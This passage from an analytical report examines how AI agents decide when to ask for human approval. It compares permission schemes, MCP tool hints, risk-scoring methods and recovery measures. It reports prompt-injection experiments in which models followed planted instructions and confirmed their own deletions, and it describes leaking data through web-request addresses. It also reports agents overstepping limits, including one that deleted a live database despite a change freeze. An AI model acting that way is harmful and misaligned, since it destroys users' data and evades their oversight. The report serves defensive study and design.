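The labels are only hints because whoever runs the server writes them. A careless or malicious operator can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol therefore requires hosts to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust, and the designers left that question to each host.

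An untrusted hint can still be useful when it marks a tool as destructive. If the hint is false, the user gets an unnecessary approval prompt, whereas a false read-only hint could lead to the user losing files. Codex therefore always asks for approval when a tool is marked destructive, even if it is also marked read-only.

The destructive hint distinguishes destroying from adding, which is not quite a measure of reversibility. Sending an email only adds something, yet the sender can't reliably recall it, whereas version control can restore a file's old text after an overwrite destroys it. The open-world hint is the closest to visibility, but it would be "yes" for both a web search that no one notices and a public post. None of the hints identifies who owns what the tool changes.

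A tool's danger can also depend on the other tools in the session. Reading private email is less worrying if the agent can't send anything out. Members of the MCP community have proposed additional hints, including one from GitHub and OpenAI about trust and sensitivity.

Developers provide little information even through the four existing hints. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in the protocol's official registry. The destructive hint was present on 65.8% of tools, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructive hint that could apply, whether true or false, and 3.1% were marked destructive.

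One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints, but the share with a meaningful label saying whether they were destructive was still 11.7%. Trofimov and Novikov didn't run the tools, so they don't know how many labels are correct. They also left out servers that users install on their own computers.

### Whether anyone is asked

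The protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require the host or the server to ask for approval. The host can show an approval prompt before passing on the call. If the host supports it, the server can also send a question for the host to show the user. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines host and server code to find out whether the user is asked before a destructive call.

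The study counts a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition groups permanent loss with disclosure, so the results can't show whether hosts treat the two differently.

On the server side, an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step, based on a sample of 1,000 code repositories (error range 82% to 95%). Another 8.9% require a confirmation that the model can give itself, for example by adding "confirm=true" to the call. Fewer than 1% ask a person to confirm. About 70% of destructive tools aren't labeled as destructive.

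Of 41 popular open-source hosts (applications and developer toolkits), 32 have no approval step in their default setup. Seven show an approval prompt, Codex decides whether approval is needed from the tool's labels, and Qwen Code uses a reviewing model. Some server developers nevertheless assume that the host will ask. One mapping tool's instructions leave out a confirmation step "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

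Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of pairs, the call would run without enforced human approval. The share falls to 47.5% if the calculation includes seven closed-source products, among them Claude Code and Cursor. Every pair has equal weight in these percentages, so they don't measure how often people use the unguarded pairs.

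One experiment tested whether a confirmation that the model can give itself offers any protection. The agent had permission to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. The server required "confirm=true" for deletions. Even when the planted text didn't mention this flag, models that attempted the second deletion set it themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 cases. The tests used five inexpensive models, one of which never attempted the deletion, so stronger models may resist such instructions better. But any model that has decided to delete something can set the flag.

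If hosts asked before every call to a tool that isn't marked read-only or non-destructive, the share of unapproved pairs would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would get many more unnecessary questions. Among tools that a keyword search had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Making every host pass on servers' questions would interrupt people much less, but would leave 56.7% of pairs unapproved because so few servers send any.

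AI models labelled the tools, so the estimates depend partly on their judgements. Two people checked 60 of the labels and disagreed with a few, always because they thought the action, such as renaming a project, was reversible or harmless. Removing similar cases would cut the number of tools counted as destructive by about 12%. The study also looked only at default settings, and it checked whether a prompt exists, not whether anyone reads it.

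### Which properties each scheme uses

The schemes differ in what they check first and how directly they check the rest. Only Claude Code's instruction explicitly lists visibility to other people as a reason to ask for approval.

| Scheme | Locality | Reversibility | Third-party visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's instruction | The agent judges whether the action affects shared systems | The agent judges whether the action is hard to undo | The agent checks with the user before actions that others can see |
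| Claude Code's auto mode | **First test:** is this an edit inside the project folder? Later rules ask whether the agent created the item | Block rules for permanent loss, plus a check for uncommitted work | Block rules for data leaving trusted places, and a check on whether a push goes somewhere public |
| Codex | **First test:** does the action stay inside the sandbox? | Version control affects the recommended access, and the reviewer considers irreversible damage | Network access is off by default, and the reviewer looks for private data going to untrusted places |
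| Magentic-UI | No separate test | **First test:** is this type of action always, maybe or never irreversible? | Counts only if the model treats being seen as irreversible |
| MCP hints | No label for ownership or for how far effects spread | The destructive hint is a rough substitute | The open-world hint covers contact with outsiders, but not whether they see the action |

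## When a single risk ladder ranks actions wrongly

Claude Code's written instruction tells the agent to ask before deleting the only copy of someone's research notes (example B) and before posting a false accusation in public (example C). Following it doesn't require deciding which of the two is riskier, but building a risk ladder does, because a ladder puts every action on one scale.

The argument that a ladder can get this wrong has five steps:

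1. Actions differ in reach, in reversibility and in how far outsiders can see them.
2. In some pairs of actions, one is worse on one property and the other is worse on another.
3. A ladder has to rank one action in each pair higher, or put them level.
4. For these pairs, the properties alone don't determine which ranking is right.
5. The ranking therefore depends on the rule for combining the properties.

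B and C are enough to establish the second step, and the third follows from the definition of a ladder. The fourth is the most open to challenge, because the amount of harm each action does might determine how the actions rank.

Many pairs of actions don't raise this problem. Deleting a company's live customer database (E) reaches further than deleting one user's notes, more outsiders notice it, and it is just as permanent, so any sensible rule should rank it at least as high.

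### Scoring the five examples

The scores below run from 0 to 2. They are made up to show how different rules behave, and nobody has measured them.

| Action | Reach | Irreversibility | Exposure | Sum | Highest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: edit a file under version control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: delete the only copy of the notes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C: post a false accusation | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
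| D: change a shared test server's setting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E: delete the live customer database | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The five actions form ten pairs. In seven of them, one action is at least as bad as the other on every property. The other three pairs are B and C, B and D, and C and E, and their order depends on the rule:

- Reach alone puts B level with A, so deleting the notes gets no more checking than a routine edit.
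- Irreversibility alone puts C level with A.
- Exposure alone ranks C above E and puts B level with A.
- The sum ranks them E, C, B, D, A. If the agent asks for approval at 3 or more, B goes through.
- The highest score puts B, C and E level. An approval gate would stop all three, but a reviewer with time for only one couldn't tell from the score that E should come first.
- The product is 0 for everything except E, because a 0 on any property cancels the others.

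Lowering the sum's threshold to 2 would catch B, but it would also stop every action that scores 1 on two properties, such as a change to a shared document that takes a few minutes to undo. Questions about those actions would use up the reviewer's attention.

Changing the weights also helps. If irreversibility counts double, B scores 4 and C still scores 3, so a threshold of 3 flags both but not D. But the scores don't show that double is the right weight, and weights that work for five examples may misrank a sixth.

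The numbers are also partly arbitrary. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways to number the same five labels from "very low" to "very high", including 1 to 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. These scales are ordinal, meaning they show which level is worse but not by how much, so adding or multiplying their numbers has no defined meaning. If the worst level of irreversibility counts as 4 instead of 2, the levels of irreversibility stay in the same order, but B moves above C in the sum.

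The conflict between B and C also depends on scoring C as reversible. If the accusation counts as irreversible because readers will remember it, C scores 1, 2 and 2, which is at least as bad as B on every property. A thank-you email would then also score 2 for irreversibility.

No rule for combining the three scores would correct every error. Deleting a worthless temporary file that has no backup is local, irreversible and invisible to third parties, so it gets the same scores as deleting the notes. Telling the two deletions apart requires some estimate of what the user loses.

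### Evidence from older risk scores

A risk matrix is a table that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority level. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

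Krisper repeats an example from Cox's work that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small spills count as negligible and the large one as marginal or critical. The matrix therefore ranks the weekly leak higher, even though the more frequent leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, over five times as much.

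Cox also warns that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. A small example shows how. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as low. A hazard that is low on both gets low priority, and one that is high on only one of them gets medium priority. Compare these two:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Priority | Expected harm |
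|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

The matrix ranks the second hazard higher, although the first does more than twice as much harm on average. If probability and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do here, the matrix gets the order wrong every time it compares a low-priority hazard with a medium-priority one.

Something similar may happen in the middle of a ladder for agents' actions. Once a guard has allowed the actions that score low on all three properties and blocked those that score high on all three, many of the remaining actions will score high on one property and low on another. Among these, a high score on one property tends to go with low scores on the others, even if the three scores are positively correlated across all actions.

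Cox's results don't transfer exactly, though. The matrix can be checked against a correct order because expected harm is frequency times severity, but there is no agreed formula for combining reach, irreversibility and exposure.

### Multiplying three ratings

Failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to look for weak points in a design, is closer to the problem with agents because it combines three ratings. Engineers rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 on its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect in advance, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number.

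In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings have only 120 different products. Fifteen combinations score 360, which is higher than about 86% of all combinations. One describes a fault that makes a car unsafe without warning, and another describes a flaw in the car's fit and finish. Both would affect about one car in three. They score the same because the designers have a fairly good chance of catching the dangerous fault before production and no chance of catching the cosmetic one.

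*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) also notes that the product responds unevenly to small changes in the ratings. Raising one rating by a point adds 1 to the product if the other two ratings are both 1, but 100 if they are both 10.

Krisper objects that being detectable doesn't make a hazard less severe. Having more people see an agent's action can reduce the harm, as with the wrong server setting, or increase it, as with the accusation. A rule that always adds points for exposure, or always subtracts them, is therefore wrong about some mistakes.

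Wheeler suggests sorting by severity first, then using likelihood to break ties, and detection to break any that remain. This avoids arithmetic on ranks, but someone still has to choose which rating comes first. Applied to the five examples, the method gives three different orders:

| First | Second | Third | Order, from most to least risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Reach | Exposure | E, B, C, D, A |
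| Exposure | Irreversibility | Reach | C, E, B, D, A |
| Reach | Irreversibility | Exposure | E, C, D, B, A |

If reach comes first, changing a setting on the test server ranks as riskier than deleting the notes. With this method, a one-point difference in the first rating also outweighs any difference in the others. A reader commenting on Wheeler's column asked whether a failure rated 8, 1 and 1 is really a higher risk than one rated 7, 9 and 9.

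A more recent handbook for the car industry replaces the product of the three ratings with a table lookup, so that low ratings elsewhere can't cancel a high severity, according to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's guide. A similar table would be practical for agents, since three properties with three levels each give only 27 combinations. Someone would still have to judge each combination, but others could see and dispute those judgements.

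Scores also go out of date. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog discusses DREAD, which scores a software bug by averaging five ratings, including how easily someone could discover it. That rating can go from 1 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday if somebody publishes the bug. This adds 1.8 to the average, which can take a bug from well below a threshold of 6.5 to above it. The risk of an agent's public post can also rise after the guard has scored it, if a popular site links to a page that almost nobody had visited.

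### Taking the highest score

Using the highest score prevents a bad property from disappearing among good ones. The US government does this when it decides how much protection its computer systems need. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, rates the impact of three kinds of loss as low, moderate or high:

- confidentiality, which fails when someone discloses information without authorisation
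- integrity, which fails when someone alters or destroys information without authorisation
- availability, which fails when people can't get at the information or the system.

FIPS 199 rates a system separately for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the system holds several types of information, it gets the highest rating among them for each kind of loss. In one of the standard's examples, a system that controls the power supply to a large military installation ends up with a moderate rating for confidentiality and high ratings for integrity and availability.

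A companion standard, FIPS 200, reduces the three ratings to one level by taking the highest. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) explains how that level determines the list of security measures an agency starts from. Under this rule, the power system is high-impact, and so is a system that holds only sensitive police investigation files, which FIPS 199 rates high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. Both start from the same list, although the main danger is a loss of power in the first case and a leak in the second.

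NIST justifies this by saying that the three kinds of loss depend heavily on one another and a failure in one usually affects the others eventually. That seems reasonable for a whole system, since an intruder who can read its files may soon be able to alter them. It is less convincing for a single agent action, because an agent can delete the notes without disclosing them, or post the accusation without destroying anything.

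For US national security systems, CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps all three ratings instead of combining them into a single level, because the security measures can then be more specific and need less adjustment later. The difference may matter less in practice, since civilian agencies also adjust their security measures after choosing a level.

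Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent, uses a version of the highest-score rule. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give the instructions for the model that reviews actions whose type may be irreversible. It considers four questions:

- whether the action could affect someone's safety or security
- whether it could be irreversible or complicated to undo
- whether it affects data, privacy or the state of the system
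- whether it could affect other users or outsiders.

One "yes" is enough to require approval. The instructions say that submitting a form and sending an email need approval, so the model would probably stop the accusation even if it classified the post as reversible. But actions of a type the developers have marked as never irreversible don't reach the model. If they had marked posting a deletable comment that way, the agent would post the accusation without anyone considering the person accused.

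Waghmare and Sufi's classes also follow an action's worst effect. They put C, E, and B without a backup in R4, the same tie as in the table of made-up scores.

### Where deployed agents could misplace B and C

Codex doesn't review actions that its sandbox allows. If the notes are in a folder the agent can write to, a shell command that deletes them would normally go ahead, just as a routine edit would.

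Codex's precautions around version control reduce this risk, because the user can restore any committed notes. Uncommitted notes are still at risk, as are notes in a folder without version control where the user has let the agent write.

OpenAI's guide to automatic review doesn't mention taking a snapshot before a deletion. It does recommend rules for specific commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, but as a way to reduce the number of reviews. It also suggests making more folders writable if the agent keeps asking about mundane actions. That saves attention, but deletions in those folders would also go unreviewed.

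Claude Code's auto mode sends shell commands to the reviewing model even when they affect only the project. The model would therefore review a command to delete the notes, but might still approve it.

An agent given only the later Claude Code instruction that Milco found might make the opposite mistake and treat a public post as harmless because its author can delete it.

Auto mode's reviewer is stricter about some deletable posts. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, an agent tried to share a script through GitHub Gist, a service for publishing text and code. The reviewer is meant to block this because the user may consider the script confidential, even though someone could delete the page later. A rule against leaks wouldn't necessarily stop the false accusation, though, because it may contain nothing confidential. The reviewer would have to detect the harm to the person accused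 or apply another rule.

### Two sets of labels for the same tools

Waghmare and Sufi measured how often two ways of labelling tools lead to different decisions about approval. One is their own registry of tools, with its classes from R0 to R4. The other starts from the yes-or-no hints in the Model Context Protocol and turns them into a class by asking these questions in order:

1. Does the tool only read? If so, it is R0.
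2. If not, does it deal with outside people or systems? If so, it is R4.
3. If not, might it destroy something? If so, it is R3, and otherwise R1.

The order of the questions also affects the rating. A tool that adds a comment to an outside website is rated R4 before anyone asks whether it destroys anything, and no combination of hints produces a rating of R2.

Of the 481 tools for which they could find comparable hints, 118 (24.5%) got a different class from the registry. If the agent has to ask for approval from R2 upwards, 61 tools fall on opposite sides of the line:

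| | Hints require approval | Hints don't require approval |
|---|---|---|
| Registry requires approval | 130 | 20 |
| Registry doesn't require approval | 41 | 290 |

Of the 20 tools that only the registry would stop, the registry labels 14 irreversible. Of the 41 that only the hints would stop, the hints describe 38 as tools that do more than read and that deal with the outside world, which is enough to put them at R4.

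For about one tool in eight in this comparison, whether the user gets asked depends on which labels the software uses. These counts don't measure errors, because nobody knows whether either set of labels is correct.

### A replay of recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also tested several approval policies on 2,158 recorded runs from two existing benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, the agent encountered planted instructions meant to divert it from its task. The other 1,209 contained no attack. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. They then worked out which recorded actions each policy would have held for approval.

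Their main policy, the session guard, takes account of what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, a later call that could send data out counts as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as such a call, even though it looks like reading, because the agent can leak private data by putting it in the address it requests.

| Policy | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
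|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about actions that write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat every web visit as irreversible | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard held 11 more attack actions than a rule that asks about every action that writes, and it added only nine requests in the harmless runs. All 11 depend on treating a web visit as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the number of attack actions the guard held fell from 29 to 18.

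The last row suggests that tracking the session contributed little on these runs. Treating every web visit as irreversible caught the same 29 actions and needed only seven more requests than the session guard. This is some evidence for ladders, because moving one kind of action to a higher rung fixed most of the problem. Tracking the session might matter more for agents that browse constantly, since they would otherwise have to ask about every page.

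The replay also has limits as a test of safety. The runs all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model, and 29 attacks is a small sample. Some of the held actions might still have gone ahead, since users approve most permission prompts.

### Whether expected harm solves the problem

The strongest case for a single ladder is that it can rank actions without an arbitrary rule. Someone could multiply the size of each harm an action might cause by that harm's probability, add up the results, and rank actions by the total, which is the harm each action does on average.

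The criticism of risk matrices supports this approach. The fuel example is a mistake because the matrix's rating doesn't match the quantity of fuel lost, so it is evidence against crude ratings, not against numbers in general. Krisper recommends replacing matrices with measured quantities and probability distributions. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, similarly prefers simple quantitative models combined with managers' judgement.

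Expected harm can settle the order of B and C. If there is a 5% chance that the user still needs the notes, and rewriting them would take 60 hours, the expected loss from B is 3 hours. If there is a 20% chance that someone reads the accusation before the agent deletes it, and this would harm the person it names as much as losing 10 hours, the expected loss from C is 2 hours, so B is worse. But if the tracker emails every post to its subscribers, someone will almost certainly read the accusation, which raises the expected loss from C to about 10 hours and makes C worse. The same method gives the worthless temporary file a score near 0, which no combination of the three properties could do.

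This refutes the claim that no single scale can rank such actions correctly. The five-step argument now shows only that rough scores for reach, irreversibility and exposure aren't enough to determine the order. A ladder is also always enough for deciding whether to ask, because whatever the right list of actions to ask about is, someone could score those actions 1 and everything else 0.

Finding the right number is much harder than showing that it exists. It depends on whether the notes have a backup, which is a question of reversibility, and whether the tracker emails its subscribers, which is a question of exposure. An agent often doesn't know either. If it reports only "3 hours", a reviewer can't tell that the estimate assumes there is no backup, and so can't correct it. Measuring a lost reputation and lost notes in the same unit also requires judging whose losses count and how much, and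 the accused person might not accept that judgement.

Even a perfect estimate of harm doesn't show which actions a reviewer should look at first, because that depends on how much harm the review would prevent. Suppose a permission prompt shows only the command to delete the notes, and the user realises that there is no backup 10% of the time. Suppose a person who reads the draft accusation stops it 80% of the time. With the first set of figures, the results are:

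| Action | Expected loss without review | Chance that review prevents it | Loss prevented by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: delete the notes | 3 hours | 10% | 0.3 hours |
| C: post the accusation | 2 hours | 80% | 1.6 hours |

B does more expected harm, but review prevents over five times as much loss in C. A ladder could rank actions by the loss that review prevents, but it would need a different ranking for each kind of check. For example, saving a copy before the deletion might prevent nearly all of the loss in B but would prevent none in C.

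Checks can also overlap, so the best set may not be the ones at the top of the list. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list generally fails to reduce risk as much as possible when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Choosing the measures together, as investors choose a portfolio, can reduce risk more for the same money.

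Suppose three of an agent's actions are waiting for a reviewer who has time for two checks. Two of the actions delete files from the same folder, with an expected loss of 3 hours each, and the third posts a comment, with an expected loss of 2 hours. A reviewer who works in order of expected loss would check each deletion separately and never get to the comment. Checking whether the folder has a backup would settle both deletions and leave time to check the comment.

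## Which kind of oversight each property calls for

When to check an action depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A reviewer can inspect a routine edit the next morning and reverse it, but checking whether files have a backup is useful mainly before the agent deletes them.

### Why irreversibility favours checking first

When a decision is irreversible, waiting to learn more can be the better choice even if waiting has a cost. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in work from the same year, showed this while studying problems such as whether to build on unspoiled land. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

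Suppose an agent wants to delete the only copy of a user's research notes (example B) to free disk space, which is worth 5 to the user. There is a 10% chance that the user still needs the notes, in which case the harm from losing them would be 40. Deleting them at once is worth 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 1 on average, which is better than keeping them. If the agent first asks whether the user needs the notes, it deletes them only in the 90% of cases where the user doesn't, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average. The option value is the difference, 3.5, and asking is better as long as the burden of asking is smaller than that.

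If the user could restore the notes at a loss of 1, deleting them at once would be worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4. The option value would fall to 0.1, which is rarely enough to justify interrupting the user.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) sets out several conditions that the argument depends on. The benefits must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and waiting must offer a chance to learn. A permission prompt often fails to meet the last condition. If it shows only a command and the user approves out of habit, nobody learns anything while the agent waits.

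The original result also assumes that the choice is all-or-nothing or that benefits rise in proportion to the amount chosen. Deleting a single file is all-or-nothing, but an agent can delete any portion of an archive. Economists disagree about how often the result holds in cases like the archive. Narain and colleagues argue that some conditions others had considered necessary are only sufficient, and that the remaining exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the result holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker keeps more flexibility.

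Uncertainty can greatly increase the benefit needed to justify an irreversible commitment. In a simple model of pollution policy, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) finds that the expected benefit must be at least γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ falls as uncertainty grows. If the discount rate is 4% and the harm has no trend but a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the benefit must be at least twice the cost. An agent's case is usually simpler, because one answer from the user may settle the question.

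But delay can also be irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that postponing an oil project by five years means losing the use of that oil during those years. Pindyck describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. A rule against pollution may commit firms to equipment they can't resell, while waiting may allow permanent damage. He also cites work by Kolstad showing that if at least part of the policy's cost can't be recovered, uncertainty could justify either more or less pollution at first.

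Suppose an agent notices that a computer is sending stolen customer data to an attacker. Disconnecting the computer is easy to reverse, but nobody can recover the data that leaves while the agent waits for approval. Acting is the reversible choice here, so option value favours disconnecting the computer first and asking afterwards. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn".

### Asking first or reviewing afterwards

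A simple comparison shows how much recoverability matters. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. A reviewer asked beforehand stops a share *d* of wrong actions. If the action goes ahead, someone notices an error in time with probability *m* and can then recover a share *r* of the loss. The expected costs are:

asking first = *pL*(1 − *d*) + cost of the interruption

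reviewing afterwards = *pL*(1 − *rm*) + cost of the review

This example uses illustrative values: *p* = 0.02, *L* = 1,000, *d* = *m* = 0.9, a burden of 3 for an interruption and a burden of 0.5 for a later review.

| Share of the loss that is recoverable | Asking first | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 20.5 |

Reviewing afterwards is cheaper only if at least 86% of the loss can be recovered. If none of it can be, reviewing costs more than having no check, which would cost 20, although the review might still help prevent the next mistake.

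An agent doesn't need to ask first just because an action is irreversible. If *L* is 50 instead of 1,000 and nothing is recoverable, asking first costs 3.1, reviewing afterwards costs 1.5 and doing neither costs 1. So the agent should delete a nearly worthless temporary file without asking first or having the deletion reviewed.

The benefit of asking first also depends on the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. With *d* at 0.136, asking first has an expected loss of 20.3, slightly more than not checking. Each question may also make the reviewer less careful later. If one more prompt lowers *d* by 0.01 for each of the next ten equally risky actions, it adds 2 to the expected loss, which raises the total loss from the interruption from 3 to 5.

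Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for overseeing AI in software security, predicts that at high volume, checking a sample of actions afterwards will catch more errors than approving each one. Nobody has tested this directly. A reviewer who examines one action in ten and spots 90% of the errors among them catches 9% of all errors. That is higher than the refusal rate of about 5% late in Anthropic's test sessions, but lower than the 13.6% average. Sampling would do better if someone used each error to fix its cause, but it would still come too late to prevent an irreversible loss.

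Third-party visibility can raise *m*, because outsiders who see a mistake may report it, but it can also lower *r*, because of what those outsiders have read or done in response. For example, a false accusation on a public issue tracker (example C) might be noticed within an hour and still do most of its harm.

### Making an action safer instead of asking about it

An approval gate adds a person's judgement without changing the action. Other measures change how reversible, visible or widespread the action is, which may make approval unnecessary.

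| Main problem | Measure | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local action is irreversible | Save a copy first | The user can recover the loss | Nobody notices before the copy expires |
| Outsiders will see the result | Keep a draft or delay sending | There is time to correct it before anyone sees it | Nobody reads the draft |
| The action affects someone else's property | Ask the owner, or work on a separate copy | The owner accepts the risk, or the effects don't reach them | The agent identifies the wrong owner |

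Saving a copy of the research notes could raise *r* from 0 to 0.95. Reviewing afterwards would then cost 3.4 instead of 20.5, plus the cost of the copy. The total is lower than the cost of asking first if the copy costs less than 1.6. But Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments showed that someone has to test that restoring the copy works and doesn't overwrite later changes.

A 2025 incident with Replit's coding agent shows the difference between an instruction and a recovery measure. According to Ghanem, the agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes, but a platform snapshot made recovery possible. The company then made changes that do not depend on the agent obeying an instruction. It separated development data from live data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

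Copies are unsuitable when the purpose is to make something unrecoverable. If a customer asks a company to erase their personal data, an automatic snapshot defeats the request. Without a copy to restore from, the agent has to check that it has the right customer before it deletes anything.

For public actions, a draft lets someone read the text before outsiders do. It also lets a user review several messages together. If one interruption has a penalty of 3 and covers ten drafts, the penalty is 0.3 per draft, plus the time to read it. A delayed message is weaker protection, because it goes out when the timer expires whether or not anyone has read it. A delay works best when something is likely to change in the meantime, such as a test finishing or a colleague replying.

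The check also has to come before the risky step. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a coding agent whose changes a human reviews before they are merged into the main code. That review comes too late if the agent's tests have already contacted an outside service. In a web browser, they suggest asking for approval just before a submission that is hard to reverse, not at every click. For a flight booking, the prompt should show the itinerary, travellers, final price and restrictions instead of asking only whether to proceed.

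Actions that affect shared property call for a reviewer other than the agent's user. If an agent wants to change a setting on a shared test server (example D), its user can say whether the change would help but may not know that a colleague is running a test. The colleague is likely to catch more mistakes and can decide whether to accept the risk to their own work. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend permissions that name the people affected as well as the resources. For example, access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting.

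When an action affects 10,000 customers, asking each of them is impractical, so someone responsible for the service has to decide on their behalf. The agent can limit the possible harm by trying the change on a small group first. If it starts with 100 customers and the software reverses the change as soon as an error appears, the error reaches only 1% of the 10,000. This doesn't help with mistakes that take months to show up.

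Running an action on an isolated copy can reduce its reach further. To test the security of a company's system, Ghanem would let an agent attack a replica within preset limits but would require approval for the same attack on the live system.

Long tasks need a way to undo several actions together. The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions into chunks that someone can reverse as a unit. The report assigns responsibility for reversing the effects to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in. That may not be enough when a task crosses several companies' systems, since one company can undo its own part but not a message another company has already sent.

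### What people outside the arrangement need

A customer or colleague harmed by an agent may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo propose notifying affected people and giving them an identifier for the action to cite in a complaint. A named reviewer would then examine the record and could offer a remedy.

This route would have to work for someone who never used the agent. A customer should be able to correct an error in their own record without access to an employee's software, and a colleague should be able to challenge a message sent in their name without having the original instructions. If an agent cancels a family's flights, every traveller should be able to challenge the cancellation, not only the one who booked them.

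Notifying the affected person can make errors much easier to detect. The person named in a false accusation will probably recognise it as false immediately, while the agent's user might never check. In the comparison above, notification raises *m*, but it raises *r* only if someone has the authority to correct the error.

Shi and DiFranzo found little sign of such arrangements in the 63 documents they studied. Thirty clearly discussed effects on third parties, but only six clearly showed a check before a consequential action, and only two clearly showed a way to recover from such an action. One person did most of the classifying, without an independent second reviewer, and the study didn't test whether the proposals would work.

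Keeping enough evidence to support a complaint also creates a privacy problem. A full log may contain other people's messages, so Shi and DiFranzo suggest keeping a common record and showing each audience only the part it needs. An auditor, for example, would see permissions and policy versions that an affected outsider would not. The company would have to keep the record long enough for people to discover the harm, but not indefinitely.

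### Properties the three leave out

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how freely an AI system may act. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important. The others are the severity of the consequences, time pressure, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action.

| Most freedom allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Act alone | The action is quick to undo, has minor consequences, has a reliable independent check and is hard for attackers to influence |
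| Act within preset limits while a person can intervene | All but one of those conditions hold, or there is no time for review and the action is easy to undo or independently checkable |
| Ask before each action | The consequences are serious or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
| Only advise | There is no good independent check, and the consequences are serious or an attacker could influence the action |
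| Leave the decision to a person | The action changes the requirements or the preset limits, replaces a model or turns off a safeguard |

The rule's preset limits are supposed to cover reversible actions, but its conditions would also admit an urgent, irreversible action if a good independent check existed. Ghanem also leaves each organisation to set the thresholds for "serious" and "hard to undo". The paper reports no experiment, so it is better evidence about which properties might matter than about how well this combination works.

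Locality, reversibility and visibility don't distinguish the research notes from a worthless temporary file. The most obvious factor they leave out is severity, which also determines how much any precaution is worth, because *L* multiplies the benefit of asking first.

Authorisation depends on what the user asked for. An agent might delete the same notes once because the user named the file and again because it guessed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian separate three reasons for an agent to pause:

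- Information is missing. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent needs to know which Sarah, how much and why.
- The agent can't confirm the current state, such as whether an earlier payment went through. It should make one limited check and hand the task over if that fails.
- Nobody has approved a high-impact step. The agent should state the consequences and ask.

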